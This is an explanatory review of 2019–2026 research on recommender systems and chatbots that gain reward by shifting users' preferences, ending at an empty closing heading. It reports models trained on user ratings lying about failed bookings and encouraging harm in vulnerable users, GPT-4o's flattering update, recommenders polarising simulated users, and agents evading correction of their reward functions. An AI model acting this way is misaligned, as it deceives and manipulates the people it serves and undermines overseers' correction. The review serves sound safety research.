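# Research on AI systems that change human preferences, 2019–2024

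## Russell's claim about recommender systems and the concepts behind it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items from a large collection to show a particular person. It might choose the next video, the posts at the top of a news feed or the products on an online shop's front page. Companies usually build these systems to raise some measure of use, such as clicks or viewing time. Between 2019 and 2024, a small group of researchers, mostly at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, the company DeepMind and the Mila institute in Montreal, asked whether an AI system trained to satisfy people can score better by changing what they want. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or chooses, whatever its cause. A system has an influence incentive when causing such a shift would raise its score.

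The best-known statement of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the founder of CHAI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he discussed the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. He wrote that the "solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. The system can then show users items they are likely to click on. Russell added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

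Russell's claims here have differing support. If users can change at all, it follows almost by definition that a click-maximising system could gain from changing them. His claim that extremists click more predictably is empirical, but he offered no data for it in the passage, only the remark that it is hard to imagine what articles die-hard centrists would reliably click on. His boldest claim was that existing algorithms had already changed users in this way, with consequences that included the resurgence of fascism. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism in many countries. Whether real systems behave this way has to be tested by experiment. The passage nonetheless prompted research. Ashton and Franklin (2022) name it as the origin of their paper, *The problem of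 behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*.

### A news feed as a decision problem

Russell's argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning. In the textbook setup, which Russell describes in *If We Succeed* (2022), the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The system then learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

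The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. For example, a news feed might show one reader one post at a time and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Each action is a choice of post. The reader's preferences are part of the state, and the transition probabilities include how those preferences change after each post. The feed records clicks and can't observe the preferences directly, but its rewards still depend on them.

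In an example with invented numbers, a moderate reader clicks on general-interest posts 50 per cent of the time and on partisan posts 40 per cent of the time. Each partisan post has a one-in-ten chance of permanently turning the reader into a partisan, who clicks on partisan posts 80 per cent of the time. Future clicks are not discounted. If only the next post counts, a general-interest post is better, with 0.5 expected clicks against 0.4. If the next five posts count, it is better to start with a partisan post, then show partisan posts if the reader has become a partisan and general-interest posts otherwise. This yields 0.4 + 4 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.52 expected clicks, against 2.5 from general-interest posts alone. Over four posts, the same strategy yields 1.99, against 2. Over a hundred posts, showing only partisan posts yields about 76 expected clicks, against 50 from general-interest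 posts alone.

The reward function was the same in all these cases, but the horizon differed. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system optimises, and a myopic system has a horizon of one. The converted reader is also more predictable in the way Russell described, because a guess that he will click is right 80 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Systems therefore gain more from influencing users when they optimise over longer horizons, and the later literature builds on that point. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write that systems trained by long-horizon optimisation have direct incentives to shift preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Russell narrows his claim in an endnote. He writes that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which fits a model to past clicks and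 predicts the next, may not have the effect unless the company combines it with A/B testing, in which it tries rival versions on different groups of users and keeps the better one. This exception makes sense because a test that runs for weeks favours whatever raises clicks over weeks, even if each version predicts only the next click.

The same endnote says that reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms will have the effect if they represent the user's state or history. This is harder to defend for bandits. A bandit algorithm learns by trial which option gives the highest reward, and in its standard form it optimises each choice for immediate reward. For the moderate reader above, the partisan post never gives the highest immediate reward.

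### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

The arithmetic for the news feed depends on click rates that may be unknown. A causal influence diagram allows some conclusions without those rates. It is a graph whose arrows represent causal effects and never form a loop. Its nodes are of three types: decisions, rewards (called "utilities" in the literature), and everything else that varies.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses content recommendation as an example, and a version for the news feed needs only three nodes. The recommendation is the decision, the user's preferences are an ordinary variable, and the click is the reward. An arrow runs from the recommendation to the click, because some posts attract more clicks than others regardless of who is reading, and another runs from the recommendation to the preferences, because posts can change what readers prefer.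 A third arrow runs from the preferences to the click.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive using a hypothetical in which the feed shows the same posts, but the reader has the preferences that some other choice of posts would have produced. The feed has a control incentive over the reader's preferences if this change alters the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy. If U is total reward, X is the variable in question, and X_d is the value X would take under decision d, the condition is that, given what the system observes, the expected value of U with X set to X_d differs from the expected value of U with X unchanged.

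Checking this directly would require the numbers, but there is a rule that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the variable must be both useful to control and possible to control. A chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if no move can bring that about, the prospect does not affect its play. In the fuller recommendation diagram that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts affect the clicks, but the choice of posts cannot affect those opinions, so they carry no control incentive. The user's opinions after seeing the posts can carry one, because they lie on a complete path from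 the choice of posts to the reward.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with it produces the incentive. Suppose the reader who turns partisan went on clicking at exactly the moderate's rates. The feed would gain nothing from converting anyone, though the designer might still draw the same three nodes and three arrows. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes the single-decision criteria as complete, meaning that they rule out an incentive whenever the structure of the graph is enough to do so. The criteria cannot compare the strength of two incentives, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and they assume that the causal relationships in the diagram are correct.

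The definition of a control incentive also excludes side effects. If a variable has no influence on reward, there is no incentive to control it, even if every optimal policy changes it. A feed may therefore change its readers without having a control incentive to do so.

The system's horizon also matters in these diagrams. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a diagram that follows a recommender over time. The posts at each step affect that step's reward and the user's later state, which in turn affects later rewards. When the system optimises the sum of rewards, a path runs from the current posts, through the user's later state, to a reward the system optimises. A myopic system optimises only the current reward, so this path no longer leads to a reward it optimises. How much protection this gives depends on what happens within one step.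 In the three-node diagram, the reader's preferences change before the click that earns the reward, so even a single decision can create an incentive to change them.

### Influence and manipulation

Every news feed influences its readers, and much of that influence is harmless or welcome. For example, someone who reads that a local road is flooded changes their beliefs and probably takes another route. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger surveyed existing notions of manipulation to separate such cases from objectionable ones, and grouped the factors those notions depend on into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

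Under their informal definition, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. The system may not act on the incentive if its data, training or capacity is too limited, or if the learning process settles on a merely passable policy. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive. Language models trained on internet text, for example, pick up manipulative ways of writing from that text.

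The concept of intent distinguishes systematic influence from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. One way to test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. For example, an experimenter could alter a simulated reader so that celebrity gossip, rather than partisan news, makes the reader click more in future. If the feed then switched to gossip in a way that maintained its influence, accident would be a poor explanation.

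Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. It is one difference between manipulation and persuasion, since people cannot consent to influence they do not notice and may fail to resist it. Covertness is hard to measure because users have mistaken ideas about how a feed works, its designers do not fully understand it either, and asking people whether a system changed them may itself prompt them to say yes.

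Harm is hard to define because it requires a baseline for comparison. If any change from a person's starting point counts as harm, a news service harms everyone it informs. People also change without a recommender, so a sensible baseline has to allow for that. Some influence that bypasses deliberation, such as a well-chosen default on a form, may leave people better off, though one can object that it overrides their autonomy.

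The four authors do not settle on a definition. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people against their designers' intentions, and that precautions are probably justified. Incentives are the easiest of the four axes to study formally, because a designer can often work out part of the causal structure from the training setup. Finding that a system has an influence incentive does not establish that it manipulates anyone.

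### Preferences as a moving target

Russell presented the social media case as one example of a more general mistake. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it, even when the objective leaves out something those people care about. He proposed replacing this model with three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

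CHAI researchers turned these principles into a formal model, the assistance game, earlier known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a human and a robot act together to maximise one reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes the human's actions. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to the human, because a human reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something unwanted. Russell reports a result that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched off.

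A news feed built this way would treat clicks as evidence of what the reader wants rather than as the goal. This removes one fault of the click-maximiser, but the feed could still influence the reader's preferences, because the basic game is defined with a fixed reward function for the system to discover. If the feed's choices change the reader's preferences, it can satisfy preferences better either by serving the ones the reader already has or by steering the reader toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Uncertainty about the reader's preferences does not prevent this steering, since the feed may learn the new preferences quite accurately and satisfy them in full.

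In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that his principles accommodate changing values because they direct machines to the current preferences of current people rather than to a list fixed in advance. This works for a society whose morals drift over generations, but less well when the machine helped produce the current preferences. Later in the chapter, Russell says an intelligent machine might deliberately change human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He thinks it is impossible to forbid machines from changing preferences at all, since a useful household robot would affect its owner's preferences merely by being there.

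Russell distinguishes preference change from preference update. In an update, a person who was unsure learns more about what she likes, as when she tries an unfamiliar fruit. A change does not come from such evidence, and Russell sees no obvious rational basis for one, because a person who prefers A to B has no evident reason to undergo an experience that she knows will make her choose B. He tentatively proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable. Travel, wide debate and solitary reflection might qualify as acceptable, because a person enters them without expecting to acquire any particular new preference. He admits that some people would strongly dispute that description. He advises "extreme caution" about deliberately engineering better preferences across a whole population.

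Russell's 2022 essay still lists preference change among the open research problems. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. He also warns that a machine could gradually change a person's preferences by subtly altering their surroundings, and compares this to the way culture and propaganda already fit people's preferences to existing power structures.

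In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) directed the objection at Russell's first principle. They argued that any attempt to align AI with the aim of realising human preferences is futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. They called for a "Preference Science" that would draw on psychology, economics, philosophy, law and computer science to determine how preferences form and change, and which ways of changing them people would accept.

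## Experiments on whether learning systems change people to raise their scores

An influence incentive matters in practice only if a learning system acts on it, which depends on how the system learns as well as on what earns it reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small test environments to find out which training methods lead a system to act on such an incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A news feed can cause it by changing who reads the feed, as when inflammatory posts drive moderates away, or by changing what a given reader clicks on. The shift can be welcome, as when an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer in its own data. In a news feed, however, Krueger and colleagues regard exploiting the shift as a form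 of cheating, because the designer wanted the system to improve its predictions, not to make readers easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a feed may have an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, but the incentive stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with the later mix of readers. Limited data or capacity can also keep a learner from pursuing a revealed incentive, so the researchers made their tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

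### A game against one's past self

In one reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Each round it cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round, which it cannot observe.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

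Defecting earns the agent 1/2 point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but lowers its reward in the next round by 1 point. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating is better for any agent that values a point in the next round at more than half a point in the current one. A myopic agent should defect, so a supposedly myopic learner passes the test if it defects. Cooperating corresponds to showing the moderate reader a partisan post in the earlier example.

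Plain learners passed the test, and Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimised only its current reward, but with large populations the learners often ended up cooperating. When scores are compared, a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector earns −1/2, so the training method copies the cooperator. Russell's exception for A/B testing depends on much the same effect.

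A supervised learning test showed the same pattern. Learners had to predict two random quantities. The best guess for each was 0, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Learners trained without population-based training guessed close to 0, while those trained with it often guessed above 0.5, which increased their error in the current round but reduced it in later ones.

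In the game, Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection among learners. This method keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the estimates covered immediate reward only. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its previous action, so its estimates gave extra weight to the rewards for repeated actions, which are 0 for cooperation and −1/2 for defection. The agent therefore credited its current action with the effects of its previous one. A Q-learner that observes nothing and ignores the future is in effect a bandit algorithm. This makes Russell's claim that bandits can end up influencing users more plausible than their focus on immediate reward suggests, at least where an algorithm tends to repeat its actions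 and those actions have lasting effects.

### A simulated news feed and context swapping

The same researchers simulated a news feed with several types of user and article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top of the feed for one type of user, users of that type became more interested in its topic. They also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks.

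Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and users' interests drifted faster and further. But when Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, and less drift below that level. They infer that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. If so, a company that tests a weak recommender could miss a problem that appears once the system improves. The results also depended on the simulation's user types starting out about equally common and its user base changing faster than individual interests.

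Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment is soon moved on, and another learner gets the benefit. The selection step is then less likely to favour the first learner. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every step. It was not effective in the simulated news feed.

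### A recommender that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) objected that these learners did not resemble the reinforcement learning recommenders in recent research. They studied user tampering, in which a recommender shifts users' opinions or preferences to gain more engagement later. They defined a trained recommender as exploiting user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

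In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It has a record of how often the user has clicked on posts from each source, but not the underlying probabilities. The five types of user are strong and moderate partisans on each side, and a centrist. The strong left-winger, for example, starts out clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. The researchers based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

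They trained a Q-learning agent in this environment, this time one that took later rewards into account. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, which earned few clicks at the time but polarised the user. It then showed mostly left-wing posts for the remaining half. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left and right swapped. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, because it had no way to raise a centrist's click rates. It did use it on new partisan users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

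Tampering brought little extra reward. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten posts at random and then stayed with the most successful source, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs still converged on tampering when a comparable alternative was available. The similar results also suggest that the incentive to tamper was weak in this environment, and that a designer could have avoided most of the tampering while losing few clicks.

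Both simulated feeds were built so that recommendations change users, which is open to objection. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in theirs occurs "by construction" and say they were testing whether a different training method would increase it. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that they wanted to see whether a recommender would exploit polarisation if it were possible, not to model it in detail. They accept that their result is less informative about how tampering would look in a real setting. This is a fair defence of a limited claim, because nobody programmed their agent to profile users, polarise them and then satisfy them, and it found this sequence from clicks alone. But the simulation cannot show how much real people change in response to a feed, or whether they click more afterwards.

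### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbot users can express approval more directly than readers of a feed, by giving an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the cycle of conversations and training until the ratings levelled off. The about 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-like conversations, ticket bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

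In the initial experiments, harmful behaviour could win over every simulated user, and the model learned it within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the problem. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as though it had not tried to book, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.

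Much of this behaviour wins approval without changing what anyone wants. The setting closest to a preference shift involved users who were undecided about a risky action, such as trying smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that giving every user a good experience is unrealistic.

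The researchers then made only some users in the therapy setting vulnerable, with descriptions that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately. It did not need to be told that these users were gullible. Standard tests can easily miss such selective behaviour. This model scored no worse than before training on benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

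Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

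Williams and colleagues had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and some of its reasoning also showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it may not be evidence of intent.

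The study involved no real users. It also left open whether longer horizons make influence worse. In exploratory runs, the team optimised over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

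The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the sycophancy. The company did not estimate how much the ratings had contributed compared with changes to memory and training data.

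Users who tried the new version in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI released the version because users had responded well, and later said this decision was wrong.

The episode fits the claim that training on approval can make a deployed model more likely to flatter and agree with users. It does not show that the model changed users' preferences, or that it would have gained from doing so, since agreement can earn a thumbs-up immediately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could discourage flattery that users later regret. But a model rewarded for how satisfied a person is weeks later can also gain by changing what satisfies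 that person.

### Experiments on real feeds

Randomised experiments have mostly tested whether feeds change people's attitudes, with mixed results. Whether a real platform's system has learned to change attitudes because doing so raises its reward is a separate question. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithms to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not change significantly over three months. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of the YouTube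 interface, and found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

Two experiments that targeted particular kinds of post did change people's attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to alter feeds on X. The ten-day study had 1,256 participants, including control groups, and changed feeds for the last seven days. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

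In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. This effect is small, but it included a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

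These experiments support the arrow from recommendations to attitudes in the causal diagram, but in both, researchers rather than a learning system chose how to change the feeds. They also give little evidence that polarised users are more profitable. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. The less polarising feeds tested by Stray and colleagues reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. These changes could reflect how much people enjoyed the posts rather than any change in their attitudes.

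In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the most informative of these experiments on a platform's own algorithm. In 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it. Neither switch significantly changed party allegiance or hostility between parties.

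Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after switching it off. This could help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they removed the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

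The algorithm on X therefore increased engagement and changed some opinions, but the change in opinion may have been a side effect. The posts it selected had around five times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed, so it could have been choosing posts for immediate engagement, regardless of their effect on people's views. To demonstrate user tampering, researchers would need to show that the changed users engage more later and that the system would recommend different posts if it could not change users. None of these feed experiments tested the second condition.

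*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform's content moderation campaign, which was meant to promote social good. The campaign temporarily changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behaviour, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended.

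## Methods that remove or penalise the incentive to shift preferences

Much of the work on removing influence incentives grew out of research on reward tampering, in which a system gains reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to work out which designs avoid the problem. They distinguish tampering from gaming, where a system exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it. They count Russell's social media case as tampering if the algorithms do influence users' emotions to collect more likes and the intended task is to serve useful content.

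### Five agents among rocks and diamonds

Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. At each step the agent receives

reward = w₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in the goal area),

where each weight is either +1 or −1. By mistake, the weights start out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user stands on one square and corrects both weights if the agent goes there. The weights also have squares of their own, and the agent flips a weight by stepping on its square.

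A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, so its best plan is to set the weights for rocks and diamonds to +1 and then collect both.

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. At time k, it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over later steps instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function's weights at that time. Flipping a weight then brings no reward in itself, but whether the agent avoids the user depends on how it plans. If it accounts for how new weights would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a corrected agent would stop gathering them. If it plans as though its current weights would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. However, such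 an agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Two other designs make the user's intentions matter to the agent. A direct-learning agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's input as evidence about it, as in the assistance game. If it knows the input is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right goal. A counterfactual agent predicts what its weights would have been if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, in this case going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it can infer that the weights would have favoured diamonds, so it gathers them.

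The designer of a direct-learning agent must specify how the user's input relates to what the user wants, and an error can lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction. A counterfactual agent can learn this relationship from experience, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both agents also have an incentive to gather information. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could extend to forcibly interrogating the user.

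The results assume that certain arrows are missing from the diagram. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world rather than its own weights. Every remedy except the one that ignores future changes also requires that the reward function give no information about how the world will develop. These conditions can fail. For instance, if others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by rewriting the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

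### Why most of these remedies fail for recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that a recommender's users are part of its environment, not its reward function. A news feed earns 1 point for a click both before and after the reader's preferences change. Changing those preferences alters the probability of a click, which is part of the transition probabilities, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as a form of "transition tampering".

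This difference rules out most of the remedies. The agent that plans around future changes, the direct-learning agent and the counterfactual agent all work only if the hidden quantity gives no information about future states. A reader's preferences cannot meet this condition, because they affect the clicks that make up the feed's record of the reader. If the designer deleted the clicks from that record, the feed could no longer learn which recommendations worked.

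The remedy that ignores future changes in preferences is more promising. A designer could model the reader's current preferences and reward the feed for the clicks this model predicts rather than for her actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this might work in theory, but nobody knows how to keep the model up to date. If a reader becomes interested in politics on her own, an old model will keep underestimating her interest in political posts. But if the model learns from her clicks, the feed can again earn more reward by changing her preferences.

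Even a perfect model of a user's current preferences would not fully remove the incentive to shift them, because those preferences can also affect how many posts the model scores. Suppose partisans open the feed more often than moderates. The feed could then raise its total score by making a moderate user partisan, even if the model scored every post against her old preferences, because she would visit more often.

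### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a more general method that covers this case. They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political views. A designer would struggle to specify which views a news feed should encourage, and might have no right to do so. The method removes the feed's incentive to control those views, so the designer does not have to specify them.

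The designer divides the state into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S, and chooses a default action. The system then scores each possible action by the total reward it would bring if Z developed as it would have after the default action. The score therefore includes all effects that reach the reward through S but excludes those that pass through Z. For example, a feed that treats a reader's preferences as Z counts her immediate click on a partisan post, but predicts her later clicks and visits as if her preferences had developed by default, so making her more partisan does not raise the post's score.

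Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific approach with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can barge the person into a river, which itself earns 0. An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its options as though the person stayed put. Under that assumption, the short path is still blocked after barging, so trying to take it earns 0. The agent therefore takes the long path and earns 1.

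If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path, because the person's current position is now the default. The researchers also tested an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 with a penalty of 11 for barging that it never saw in training. The ordinary agent averaged −1 with the same penalty. A designer could just add the penalty here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

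The designer can set the default by simulating how the delicate state would develop under a trusted policy, applying a rule for how it usually develops, or holding it at its present value. The counterfactual agent in the grid relies on a trusted policy, while a frozen model of a reader's preferences holds the state fixed.

All of these methods require a causal model of the user. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally cannot measure the effect these methods need, because it combines two histories that cannot both happen, one in which a reader saw a partisan post and one in which her preferences developed as if she had not. A designer can compute the effect in a simulation, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

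*MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, 2025) reaches a related result without simulating a default. It optimises each action for the current step only and relies on an overseer's approval to account for the future. Under the graph rule described earlier, an agent trained this way can have a control incentive over the state and rewards of the current step, but not over later ones. The protection is weaker if the overseer is also the user, since an action that changes her preferences before she approves it could still increase the agent's reward.

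### Preference drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulated news feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the feed, reasoning that a feed may fairly win loyalty through good service. When comparing recommenders in population-based training, they scored each one as though users' interests had developed by default.

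All three ways of choosing the default reduced the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Simulating a trusted policy worked marginally better than the other two. Context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, worked less well. It kept drift low at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and ended with more drift. Farquhar and colleagues explain that context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because it reuses each copy after a fixed number of steps.

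Some drift occurred even under random recommendations, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows them the same topics more often, which changes their preferences faster whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions. The change in policy views that Gauthier and colleagues found on X gives some reason for doubt, since it may have been a side effect, which a path-specific objective would not prevent. The researchers raise the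 possibility that the posts a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. Proving that a state is stable would require ruling out harm from every ordinary way a system might behave, since one harmful case is enough to show that it is unstable.

### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

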